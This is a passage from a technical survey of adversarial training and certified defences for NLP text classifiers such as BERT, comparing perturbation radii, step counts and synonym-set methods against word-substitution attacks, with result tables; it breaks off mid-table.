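Accuracy didn't fall, even though Zhu and colleagues report that adversarial training has lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by as much as 10 points on one standard dataset and 15 on another. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) found gains from embedding shifts in pre-training too. Further pre-training improved RoBERTa only when it included the shifts.

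Zhu and colleagues' appendix contains weak evidence that larger steps remove the gain. They tested YOPO, a method that makes extra updates to the perturbation using only the first layers. They did not reduce its step size, so its steps were in effect two or three times as long as FreeLB's. Its median accuracy on SST-2 was 96.44% with steps twice as long and 96.33% with steps three times as long, both below ordinary fine-tuning. These differences again amount to one or two sentences.

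### Whether the radius reaches a synonym

Zhu and colleagues claim that an embedding attack is "strictly stronger" than a text attack. Testing this requires comparing the perturbation size ε with the distance from a word to its replacement. If an attacker replaces *n* words, each with a word at distance *d*, the total shift has length *d*√*n*.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a miniature BERT, to its nearest neighbour in the embedding table. Like SMART's radius, this distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The closest pair is 0.030 apart, the median distance is 0.106, and nine in ten tokens have a neighbour within 0.134. A token's synonyms are at least as far away as its nearest neighbour. SMART's radius of 0.00001 is 3,000 times too small to reach even the closest pair. If BERT-base's embeddings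 are on roughly the same scale, SMART never trains on a shift close to the size of a word swap.

FreeLB's radius limits the length of the whole shift, so the largest difference between neighbouring embeddings has to be converted to a length. For BERT-tiny's 128-number embeddings, a largest difference of 0.106 corresponds to a length of about 0.43 if the differences are roughly normally distributed. FreeLB's radius of 0.6 on SST-2 would then cover replacing one word with a neighbour but not quite two, which have a combined length of 0.61. By comparison, TextFooler changes about three words in an MR sentence.

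With these settings, FreeLB's last training perturbation is only about 0.36 long and mostly noise, so training doesn't use all of that radius either. The comparison is rough because the settings were for RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings have a different scale, and it doesn't support the claim "strictly stronger".

The same radius can allow different changes in wording in different models. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares the distances from words to their misspellings, synonyms and antonyms in a toy classifier with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. In that model, a radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance to a misspelling, while 0.001 reaches the closest synonyms. In BERT-tiny, 0.001 is a thirtieth of the distance between the two closest tokens. The toy model is not a transformer, and the paper warns that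 distance correlates with attack difficulty but does not determine it.

The distance thresholds used to define synonyms are not suitable values of ε for BERT, because they apply to word vectors that are separate from the classifier's embeddings. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution* (2020) counts two words as synonyms if their vectors are at most 0.5 apart, while TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For vectors of length 1, Morris and colleagues show that a minimum cosine similarity *c* is the same condition as a maximum distance of √(2 − 2*c*). A distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a similarity of 0.875, and TextFooler's threshold to a distance of 0.77.

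A radius large enough to reach the synonyms also takes in everything else within that distance. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls such regions geometric because they are built without regard to meaning. It instead proposes altering a sentence in ways that keep its meaning, embedding the altered versions and building the region around them.

### Number of steps and removing the radius

The radius is not the only limit on the shift. Normalised steps each have length α, and the projection can only shorten the result, so

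$$\|\delta_K\| \;\le\; \|\delta_0\| + K\alpha$$

If the perturbation starts at zero, *K* steps of size α can move it at most *K*α, so any radius ε above that has no effect. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Zongyi Li, Xu and colleagues use this bound to argue that the number of steps is a better control than the radius. They first varied the radius for BERT, probably not on sentiment data, since the accuracies match those they report elsewhere for AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic.

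| Method | ε | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 or none | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 or none | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

The results for a radius of 1 and for no radius are identical, as the bound implies when *K*α is below 1. Zongyi Li and colleagues write that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both increase with ε. That is true of PGD up to 0.1, but FreeLB's clean accuracy drops from 95.5% to 94.9% at the largest radius, and its accuracy under BERT-Attack is highest at the smallest. They also call 0.01 the usual value and cite the FreeLB paper, but in that paper Zhu and colleagues used 0.01 on one small task and 0.15 to 0.6 on the others. The weak results at 0.01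 therefore don't describe FreeLB as published.

Zongyi Li and colleagues removed the radius and varied the number of steps. Clean accuracy was highest at five steps for both PGD and FreeLB. Accuracy under attack kept rising until ten steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB, then fell. FreeLB probably needs more steps because it averages the loss over all of them, so the large late shifts count for less. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to very long searches, which they say produce inputs too unlike real text and damage the model when it learns them. Choosing the number of steps by clean accuracy alone would mean stopping at five and losing a good deal of robustness.

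FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the projection, run for 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The paper calls these numbers the "step size", evidently by mistake. On IMDB, FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% for undefended BERT to 45.3%, compared with 29.4% for ordinary FreeLB. Clean accuracy also rose, from 92.1% to 93.2%. Sampling error doesn't explain this increase, because it was measured on the full test set of 25,000 reviews, but it could partly reflect differences between training runs. The attacker could change only 10% of the words, so the robust accuracy is higher than it would be under TextFooler's original limits.

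### When larger steps cost accuracy

Bin Zhu, Liu and colleagues (a different group from FreeLB's) found a much less favourable trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025). They trained BERT-base on SST-2 with step sizes from 0.01 upwards. As the step size grew, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, until training no longer converged. FreeLB still converged at larger step sizes than PGD, but PGD produced more robust models. The results at a step size of 0.04 were as follows.

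| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.32% | 8.14% | 26.83% | 33.72% |
| PGD | 89.11% | 12.96% | 32.22% | 35.21% |
| FreeLB | 92.20% | 9.98% | 34.06% | 37.73% |
| TAVAT | 91.40% | 11.93% | 35.89% | 37.61% |
| TRADES | 87.19% | 9.46% | 29.53% | 35.41% |

PGD gained 4.8 points under TextFooler and lost 3.2 on unaltered text, or 28 of the 872 sentences. Whether that is worth it depends on how many texts an attacker has altered. If the share is *q*, accuracy over all texts is

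$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{attack}}$$

and PGD beats ordinary training only if *q* is above 40%. Few services face that. FreeLB lost a single sentence, so it comes out ahead at a *q* of about 6%, though the loss and the gain are both small enough to be noise. TRADES has the lowest clean accuracy in the table and barely improves on ordinary training under TextFooler.

The two groups' results differ less on IMDB. Bin Zhu and colleagues' FreeLB also raised clean accuracy there, from 91.21% to 92.14%, while PGD lowered it by 0.8 points. Length may explain part of this, because a perturbation limit applied to the whole text is stricter for long reviews. But length can't explain all of it, since PGD lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences, and by only 1.1 on AG News, whose texts are about as long. The tables don't show the spread between training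 runs, so some of the variation may be chance.

Larger or better-trained encoders lost less clean accuracy on SST-2. PGD lowered RoBERTa-base's clean accuracy by 0.8 points and raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 6.2% to 11.5%. DeBERTa-v3-base also lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy but gained only 1.4 points under attack. Bin Zhu and colleagues say these two models can tolerate larger perturbations than BERT.

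### Splitting the loss into two parts

Bin Zhu and colleagues explain why PGD costs more accuracy than FreeLB by splitting the adversarial loss. They write *x*ₜ for the embeddings after *t* steps. If a step is small, the loss changes by approximately the step times the gradient:

$$L(x_t) \approx L(x_{t-1}) + \delta_t\cdot\nabla L(x_{t-1})$$

If the step is simply α times the gradient, the gradient equals δₜ/α, and the last term becomes ‖δₜ‖²/α. Applying this to every step, back to the original text, gives PGD's loss:

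$$L(x_K) \approx L(x_0) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\|\delta_t\|^2$$

FreeLB averages the losses along the way. In their version the first step affects all *K* losses and the last step affects only one, so

$$\frac1K\sum_{t=1}^{K}L(x_t) \approx L(x_0) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\frac{K-t+1}{K}\,\|\delta_t\|^2$$

The clean loss has a weight of 1 in both formulas. The weights on the squared steps add up to *K* for PGD and (*K* + 1)/2 for FreeLB, or 5 and 3 with five steps, so PGD puts more emphasis on the shifts. The real gap is wider because the published FreeLB algorithm averages the losses measured before each step instead of after it. Its weights add up to (*K* − 1)/2, or 2 with five steps.

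The derivation assumes that the loss changes linearly within each step, that no projection shortens the shift, and that the step is proportional to the raw gradient. Bin Zhu and colleagues justify omitting the projection by citing FreeLB++, but they give no comparable reason for omitting normalisation, which their own statement of PGD includes. With normalised steps, every ‖δₜ‖²/α equals α, so the second part of PGD's loss would be the constant *K*α, which training could not reduce. The correct expression in that case is α times the sum of the grad
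norms.

The one-word classifier from the previous section shows the difference. Its ordinary loss is 0.313, and two normalised steps of 0.1 without projection raise it to 0.693. The corrected expression predicts 0.636, a little low because the loss curves upwards. The printed formula predicts 0.513 if the steps are normalised. In a training run on SST-2, Bin Zhu and colleagues found that their approximation stayed close to PGD's actual loss.

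Their further claim that the first part affects only accuracy and the second only robustness is too simple. In the one-word classifier, the gradient's length is 5(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct label, so anything that raises *p* lowers both parts.

Their method gives each step its own weight and trains on a single shifted text:

$$L\Big(x_0+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{K}w_t\,\delta_t\Big), \qquad w_t\ge 0,\quad \sum_t w_t=1$$

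All training texts share the same *K* weights. Training adjusts these weights to raise the loss and the classifier's weights to lower it. β is *K* for PGD, so setting each of the *K* weights to 1/*K* reproduces PGD. Because β stays fixed, the method shifts emphasis between early and late steps but doesn't set the balance between clean and adversarial loss. Bin Zhu and colleagues leave other values of β to future work.

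The table shows how many points the learnable weights added to each method.

| Dataset | Measure | PGD | FreeLB | TAVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Clean | −0.12 | −0.57 | +0.11 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | +3.10 | +5.71 | +6.53 |
| AG News | Clean | +0.28 | −0.13 | −0.51 |
| AG News | TextFooler | +1.50 | −0.23 | −2.44 |
| IMDB | Clean | +0.13 | −0.34 | +0.58 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | +0.81 | −0.68 | −1.70 |

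On SST-2, TAVAT with learnable weights gains far more accuracy under attack than it loses on clean texts. Its accuracy is 91.51% on clean texts and 18.46% under TextFooler, so it is more accurate overall than ordinary training if an attacker alters more than about 7% of texts. On the two datasets with longer texts, accuracy under TextFooler fell in four cases out of six. Bin Zhu and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can change a fixed share of the words has more options in a long text.

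It is also unclear how much of the gain on SST-2 comes from adapting the weights. Each weight starts at one, which contradicts the condition that the weights sum to one, and the pseudocode has no step that rescales them. If the code doesn't rescale them either, the method's PGD training starts with shifts *K* times as long as those in ordinary PGD. A fair test would compare the method with ordinary PGD at the same shift length.

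### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Altinisik and colleagues trace the common view that robustness and clean accuracy conflict to Tsipras and colleagues (2019). The argument can be illustrated with a text that has one strong cue and 100 weak ones. The strong cue is worth +1 or −1 and matches the true label 90% of the time. Each weak cue has a mean of 0.2 in the direction of the true label, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The average of the weak cues has the right sign 97.7% of the time, so an accurate classifier relies on them. An attacker who can move every cue by 0.4 shifts the mean of the weak cues from 0.2 to −0.2, and their average then has the right sign only 2.3% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong cue, so a robust classifier has to rely on that cue and accept 90% accuracy.

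Zhang and colleagues use strips of alternating labels to make a similar point about inputs that lie close together. Both arguments use constructed data. Bin Zhu and colleagues cite a reply by Yang and colleagues (2020), who proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on standard image datasets if its output changes at a limited rate near the data. The proof relies on images with different labels lying further apart than the attacker can move them. A classifier that compares the distances to the nearest example of each label then correctly labels every image the attacker can produce. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that ordinary training will find it or that it will be accurate on new data.

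In sentiment classification, the distances between word embeddings limit the choice of perturbation radius ε. "The film was good" and "the film was bad" are as far apart as the embeddings of "good" and "bad". If ε is more than half that distance, the perturbation regions around the two sentences overlap, and no classifier can be right throughout both. But ε must be at least the distance between "good" and "decent" to cover a swap of those words. Both requirements can hold only if the antonym is at least twice as far away as the synonym. Ordinary word vectors often don't meet this condition, and fine-tuning probably moves the embeddings too little to correct it. For some words, using the same ε in every direction can't give full robustness to synonyms without errors on antonyms.

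### Robust overfitting

A classifier can become more robust on its training texts while becoming less robust on new ones, which researchers call robust overfitting. Bin Zhu and colleagues suspect this happened in an experiment on SST-2, where they kept the total distance PGD covered, *K*α, at 0.4 and varied the number of steps from two (of size 0.2) to seven (of size 0.057). Accuracy under attack was highest with five or six steps and lower with seven.

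They conclude that many steps are unnecessary, and cite earlier work in which robust overfitting hinders this kind of training. Their experiment doesn't establish that overfitting is the cause, because they report only test results and don't show that robustness on the training texts was still improving at seven steps. FreeLB++'s peak at 30 steps also shows that the best number of steps depends on the method and step size. Whatever the cause, the remedy is to measure accuracy under attack on held-out texts during training and keep the version of the model that does best.

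### Ignoring real changes of meaning

A classifier can also pass synonym tests by responding too little to any change of wording. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call an altered text "fickle" if the prediction changes but the true label doesn't, as may happen when "cosy" replaces "warm". They call it "obstinate" if the true label changes but the prediction doesn't, as may happen when "unfunny" replaces "funny".

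They trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms during training. They then attacked the models by substituting synonyms and, separately, one antonym per text. The figures below are attack success rates on MNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
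| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced (triplet) | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made the models far more robust to synonyms but also more likely to miss a real change in meaning. BERT's clean accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 83.8%, so the usual measures would not have revealed this problem. Smaller training batches made the problem worse, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the synonym examples. They say A2T does the same harm, but their results show little or none. On a second task, detecting duplicate questions, A2T lowered BERT's antonym success rate from 44.9% to 36.3%.

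Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, trains on both kinds of example. The triplet version adds the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,x_{\text{syn}}) + m - d(x,x_{\text{ant}})\big)$$

where *d* is the distance between the model's representations of two texts and *m* is a margin, set to 1. The loss falls as the synonym version moves closer to the original and the antonym version moves away. It cut antonym successes by about 40% and gave up much of SAFER's protection against synonyms.

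None of these experiments used sentiment data or embedding-space training, and replacing verbs with their negated forms produced a trade-off on only one of the two tasks. There is still a clear risk for sentiment, because one antonym often reverses a review's meaning, and a large ε trains the model to keep the same label for every embedding within ε of the original, whatever word it represents.

### A tuning procedure

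The published settings disagree too much to copy, so the radius has to come from measurements on the model and data at hand.

1. Take a few hundred opinion words from the training set and list synonyms and antonyms that readers accept for each. Compute the distances in the classifier's own embedding table, using the same norm as the training code. Multiply the typical synonym distance by the square root of the number of words that an attacker may change. This gives the radius that would cover a typical attack. Half the distance to a typical antonym gives a warning level.

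2. Fine-tune without a defence on at least three random seeds, and record the spread in clean accuracy. A later change smaller than this spread tells nothing.

3. Start with five steps from a zero start and no projection, so that *K*α alone sets the greatest length. Try values of *K*α that double each time, from well below the synonym distance until clean accuracy clearly falls or training stops converging. If the code projects, check that ε isn't silently overriding the step size.

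4. For each value, measure clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on a development set, with the same attack and the same filters throughout. Then vary *K* at the best length. Clean accuracy and robustness may peak in different places, as they did for FreeLB++.

5. Replace one opinion word in each of a few hundred reviews with an antonym, have readers confirm that the sentiment has changed, and count how often the classifier still gives the old label. Reject any setting that makes this count rise noticeably, even if clean accuracy has held.

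6. Estimate the share *q* of texts that an attacker is likely to alter, and choose the setting with the highest accuracy over all texts. For a service that expects one altered review in a hundred, a loss of one point in clean accuracy has to buy 99 points under attack, so only settings that cost almost nothing are worth using. A moderation system under constant attack can accept a larger loss.

7. Retrain the chosen setting on new seeds and test it once on data that played no part in the choice, including an attack that the tuning didn't use.

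## Training on altered text and on sets of synonyms

A perturbation radius is the same in every direction, so one large enough to include a word's synonyms often includes its antonyms too. Researchers avoid this either by training on sentences that an attack algorithm has altered or by letting each embedding move only among the words on a list of synonyms. With a list, some methods can prove that no permitted substitution changes a prediction. However, the defender has to guess how the attacker will choose words.

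### Altered sentences, made once or made afresh

The simplest method is to attack a trained classifier, add the altered sentences that fool it to the training set under their original labels, and train again. These sentences exploit the weaknesses of one set of weights, and those weaknesses change easily. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked BERT with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy on IMDB to 3.5%. They then fine-tuned BERT again with a different random seed. The new model classified 77% of the same altered reviews correctly, but a fresh attack cut its accuracy to 1.6%. Altered sentences made before training probably also fool the model less often as its weights change.

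A2T therefore attacks the model again before each epoch, or pass over the data. Yoo and Qi train as follows.

1. Train for one epoch on ordinary text.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack the current model, text by text, until the successful attacks amount to 20% of the training set. Skip any text on which the attack fails.
3. Train for one epoch on the original and altered texts, giving both losses equal weight.
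4. Repeat the second and third steps until the model has had three such epochs.

Generating adversarial examples before every batch would keep them more up to date with the model, but the attack needs a separate sentence encoder, and Yoo and Qi could not fit both the encoder and the training on one GPU.

A2T's gradient ranking makes these repeated attacks practical. It takes one forward and one backward pass per text, whereas deleting each word in turn takes about 215 forward passes for an average IMDB review. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews and generated altered versions of 20% of them per epoch, so three epochs require 12,000 successful attacks. Deletion would use about 2.6 million passes on ranking alone. The 20% share also gave a more robust model than the larger shares they tried.

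A2T training cut the success rate of the A2T attack against BERT from 42.9% to 12.7% on IMDB and from 20.9% to 13.2% on MR. This is the easiest test for a defence, because the model was trained on the same attack. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB and from 85.40% to 85.61% on MR. When training used replacements from a masked language model, clean accuracy fell to 93.05% on IMDB and 83.80% on MR. Yoo and Qi consider these replacements more likely to change the meaning.

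### Putting back the last word

A word-substitution attack stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes, so the classifier still gets the sentence right just before the last substitution. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, train on that version of the sentence. Their method, FADA (friendly adversarial data augmentation), runs the attack and then restores the last word it changed. In the earlier TextFooler example, FADA would restore "warm" and train on "a warm and quietly comical film". This removes the doubtful replacement "tepid", so FADA probably adds fewer wrong labels than training on the attack's final output would.

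The idea came from an experiment on SST-2. A model trained only on fully altered sentences learned them almost perfectly but classified only about 15% of ordinary test sentences correctly. Restoring one word in each training sentence raised test accuracy to about 93%. Zhu, Gu and colleagues conclude that examples do great harm once they cross the decision boundary, the line between inputs labeled positive and those labeled negative.

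A simpler explanation is that the new model learns to reverse the original classifier's predictions. Guessing would score about 50%, so a model that scores 15% is systematically wrong. Every successful attack produces a sentence that the original classifier gets wrong, so a new model can fit such data by reversing the original's rule. The original is right on about 92% of ordinary sentences, so the reversed rule would be right on about 8%. Adding the original sentences to the training set removes most of this shortcut, and accuracy then falls far less. The table shows BERT's results on SST-2, with TextBugger limited to 15% of the words.

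| Added sentences | Embedding shifts | Clean accuracy | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.4% | 38.5% |
| Fully altered | None | 92.2% | 42.0% |
| FADA | None | 92.7% | 44.4% |
| None | FreeLB++, 30 steps | 93.4% | 47.4% |
| Fully altered | FreeLB++, 30 steps | 90.9% | 51.5% |
| FADA | FreeLB++, 30 steps | 92.7% | 53.8% |

Training on fully altered sentences alone reduced the number of correctly classified test sentences by two out of 872. Combining these sentences with FreeLB++ lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 0.7 for FADA, which was also more robust. FADA's sentences lie near the decision boundary, so the gradient search has less distance to cover. With one gradient step, FADA reached 49.0% accuracy under attack, slightly more than FreeLB++ alone reached with 30 steps. Zhu, Gu and colleagues generate the sentences once and reuse them, so, like any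 fixed set, the sentences may become outdated as the model changes during training.

### Mixing clean and altered examples

An attack finds only a tiny fraction of the harmful versions of a text. Si and colleagues create further training points by averaging pairs of texts. Their paper calls the method AMDA, but later work calls it MixADA. For two texts with internal vectors *h* and labels *y*, it computes

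$$\hat h = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda)h_j, \qquad \hat y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The pairs are random too, and either text may be original or altered. If λ is 0.7 and the pair consists of an altered positive review and an ordinary negative one, the model should give the mixture a 70% probability of being positive. The mixing takes place inside BERT, at layer 7, 9 or 12. One version, SMix, mixes only the vectors at the opening marker, and another, TMix, mixes those at every position. The model also trains on the unmixed texts in the usual way.

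Under TextFooler attacks on SST-2, BERT kept 3.0% accuracy with ordinary training, 9.0% when trained on altered sentences and 4.6% with SMix alone. With both, it kept 17.4%, a gain larger than the sum of the separate gains, and its clean accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.2%. However, TextFooler also produced the altered training sentences. Whether SMix or TMix is better is also unclear. On 488 IMDB reviews, BERT kept 17.4% accuracy with SMix and 4.5% with TMix, while RoBERTa kept 49.2% with SMix and 51.8% with TMix.

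Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, mix weights instead of texts. They keep the pre-trained model fixed and train two adapters, small sets of extra weights, one on clean and one on altered text. Their method, AdpMixup, combines the adapters afresh for each text it classifies:

$$\theta(x) = \theta_0 + \beta(x)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} + \big(1-\beta(x)\big)\,\Delta_{\text{adv}}$$

θ₀ stands for the pre-trained weights and each Δ for an adapter. To set β, Nguyen and Le use entropy, which is low when the model is sure of its answer and high when it is not. They measure the clean model's entropy *H* on 100 training texts, note the lowest and highest values, and compute

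$$\frac{H_{\max}-H(x)}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}$$

for each new text. β is the average of this and a similar quantity from the adversarial adapter.

Suppose the limits are 0.01 and 0.69. The example review has a positive probability of 0.94, which gives an entropy of 0.23 and a value of 0.68, so the clean adapter dominates. The version with "toasty" has a probability of 0.46 and an entropy of 0.69, so the value is zero and the adversarial adapter dominates. The defence is weak against attacks that make the clean model confidently wrong. If an attack lowers the positive probability to 0.02, the value is 0.87 and the clean adapter dominates despite its wrong prediction. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, when the entropy is still high, but an attacker who knew about the defence could keep lowering the probability.

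AdpMixup raised RoBERTa's average accuracy across five tasks, two of them sentiment, from 49.7% to 71.4% on texts altered by known word-level attacks, while accuracy on clean texts slipped from 91.7% to 91.6%. A single model trained on both clean and altered texts reached 65.6% on altered texts and 89.8% on clean ones. The texts were altered in advance, so these results don't show how well AdpMixup would withstand an attack aimed at it. If a new attack appears, the defender only has to train another adapter.

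### Aligning clean and altered text

A2T training also brings the summary vectors of original and altered texts closer together, although nothing in its loss asks for this. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, make it an explicit aim. They attack 10% of the training texts once, then minimise the ordinary loss plus λ times a distance between the summary vectors of the original texts and those of the altered ones. The distance that worked best was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

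$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(h,h') + \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(h,a)$$

Here *h* and *h′* are vectors of original texts, *a* and *a′* are vectors of altered texts, and *k* is a similarity function that is near 1 for close vectors and near 0 for distant ones. MMD is zero when the two groups of vectors have the same distribution, even if no altered text has the same vector as its original.

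Formento and colleagues used TextFooler's sentences in three ways on MR, which separates the effect of the method from that of the extra data.

| Use of the altered sentences | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 13.8% |
| Added to the training set | 85.6% | 11.8% |
| Separate loss term with the correct labels | 86.8% | 18.4% |
| Alignment by MMD | 85.8% | 39.0% |

The choice of distance strongly affects the result. With Euclidean distance, BERT scored 8.0%, worse than with no defence. Two other measures of the gap between distributions gave 21.0% and 28.6%.

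MMD doesn't use labels, so in principle the altered and original reviews could match overall even if altered positive reviews landed among the negative originals. The ordinary loss wouldn't correct this because it covers only unaltered text. Formento and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit robustness and suggest aligning each class separately, which should be easy to try for sentiment because there are only two classes.

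### The convex hull of a word's synonyms

With a list of synonyms, a defender can go back to shifting embeddings and still exclude most unrelated words. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replace each word's embedding with a weighted average of the embeddings in its synonym set:

$$\hat v(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\,v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij}\ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}=1$$

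The set contains *T* words, *s*ᵢ₁ to *s*ᵢ_T, including the original. All weighted averages of these words' embeddings form the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every embedding. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the embeddings.

The one-word classifier from earlier has weights (3, 4) and gives "funny", at (0.20, 0.10), a score of 1.00. Suppose "funny" has three synonyms.

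| Word | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| amusing | (0.30, 0.05) | 1.10 |
| comical | (0.05, 0.10) | 0.55 |
| humorous | (0.25, 0.20) | 1.55 |

Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the point (0.175, 0.075), halfway between "amusing" and "comical", with a score of 0.825. The hull is the triangle with the three synonyms at its corners. "Funny" lies inside it, with weights of about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21. The table compares the hull with two other regions that contain all four words.

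| Region | Area | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.018 | 0.55 |
| Smallest box with sides along the axes | 0.038 | 0.35 |
| Circle around "funny", radius 0.15 | 0.071 | 0.25 |

The hull is the only shape whose lowest score belongs to a real word. Training on the box or the circle would prepare the classifier for inputs that no substitution can produce. The difference is much larger in BERT, because the hull of four words has at most three dimensions while a ball extends in all 768.

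In a deep network, the worst point of the hull may lie between words. Dong and colleagues' method, ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), therefore penalises the entropy of the weights during the search. Equal weights on "amusing" and "comical" have an entropy of 0.69, while putting all the weight on one word gives an entropy of zero, so the penalty pushes the search towards real words. With a convolutional network on IMDB, the penalty raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7% and clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2%. The search keeps the weights valid by passing unrestricted numbers through a softmax, so it needs no projection.

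ASCC looks for the point where the prediction differs most from the original prediction, not where the loss is highest. In the example, it would choose "humorous" over "comical" because the KL divergence is 0.027 for "humorous" and 0.021 for "comical". But "humorous" makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. Methods that shift embeddings and use a consistency loss have the same weakness.

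On IMDB, ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. Its overall accuracy is therefore higher than that of ordinary training only if an attacker alters more than about 21% of texts. The attack also chose replacements from the synonym set used in training, which favours the defence.

Much of the protection seems to come from the word embeddings. Each average depends on the embeddings of all the synonyms, so one training step adjusts them all. Dong and colleagues copied the resulting embeddings into a new LSTM, froze them and trained the rest normally. Compared with an LSTM using standard word vectors, accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4% instead of 7.9%, and clean accuracy was 84.1% instead of 88.5%. Giving all synonyms one shared embedding would be simpler and rule out any effect from swapping them, but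 chains of synonyms then merge words with quite different meanings, and accuracy was 71.3% with or without the attack.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) describes DNE, which uses the same region but starts from a random point. DNE draws the weights for that point from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to one, and then follows the gradient to a more harmful point. It can also include synonyms of synonyms, which covers more substitutions but brings in words more distant from the original. Dong and colleagues object that DNE's search may drift away from real words because it has no constraint to keep it near them.

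### Guarantees from interval bounds

A search inside the hull can miss the worst point, so ASCC and DNE guarantee nothing. In 2019, two groups led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang replaced the search with a proof, using interval bound propagation. They put the smallest box around each word's synonyms and work out, layer by layer, how low and how high every number in the network can go. For a layer with weights *W* and bias *b*, and a box with centre *c* and half-widths *r*, the limits are

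$$Wc + b \;\pm\; |W|\,r$$

where |*W*| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the example, the centre is (0.175, 0.125) and the half-widths are (0.125, 0.075). The score is therefore 1.025 ± 0.675, or between 0.35 and 1.70. It can't fall below zero, so no synonym changes the label. Training lowers the loss at the worst end of the range, which also makes the range narrower.

The guarantee covers every combination of substitutions, even if the attacker changes every word. Dong and colleagues put the average number of combinations for an IMDB review at 6¹⁰⁸, far too many to test. But the guarantee applies only to words in the synonym set, and doesn't ensure they are good synonyms. If the set for "riveting" includes "baffling", the guarantee holds only if the classifier ignores a real change of opinion.

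The proof can fail even when no attack exists. Suppose the other words in a sentence contribute −0.45 to the score. The lower limit is then −0.10 and the proof fails, but the worst real synonym still gives a score of 0.10. The limits also widen from layer to layer, because the method treats numbers as independent even when they come from the same word. For example, *x* − *x* is always zero, but if *x* lies between 0.35 and 1.70, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1.35 to 1.35. The method therefore suits shallow networks better than a twelve-layer transformer, although Shi and colleagues adapted it to transformers in 2020.

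Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It can't exceed accuracy under an attack that stays within the same synonym set, because such an attack can't change the label of a text with a correct proof. For networks trained with the Jia group's method, Dong and colleagues report accuracies under the genetic attack on IMDB of 75.0% for a convolutional network and 64.7% for an LSTM, so certified accuracy on those texts can be no higher. Even for these small networks, clean accuracy was much lower than after ordinary training, at 81.0% rather than 87.2% for the convolutional network and 76.8% rather than 88.5% for the LSTM.

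### Guarantees from random versions

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including BERT. It makes many randomly altered versions of a text, classifies each one and returns the majority label. SAFER alters the text by replacing words with random synonyms, and RanMASK by replacing random words with the mask token.

The proof rests on how much the random versions of the original and altered texts overlap. Suppose RanMASK leaves *k* of a text's *L* words visible and the attacker has changed *d* of them. If the mask hides all the changed words, the original and altered texts give exactly the same version. The chance that at least one changed word stays visible is

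$$t = 1 - \binom{L-d}{k}\Big/\binom{L}{k}$$

so the attack can move the correct label's share of the votes by at most *t*. With two labels, the majority is safe if that share was above 50% plus *t*. The table gives the share needed for a 20-word sentence.

| Words left visible | One word changed | Two words changed | Three words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
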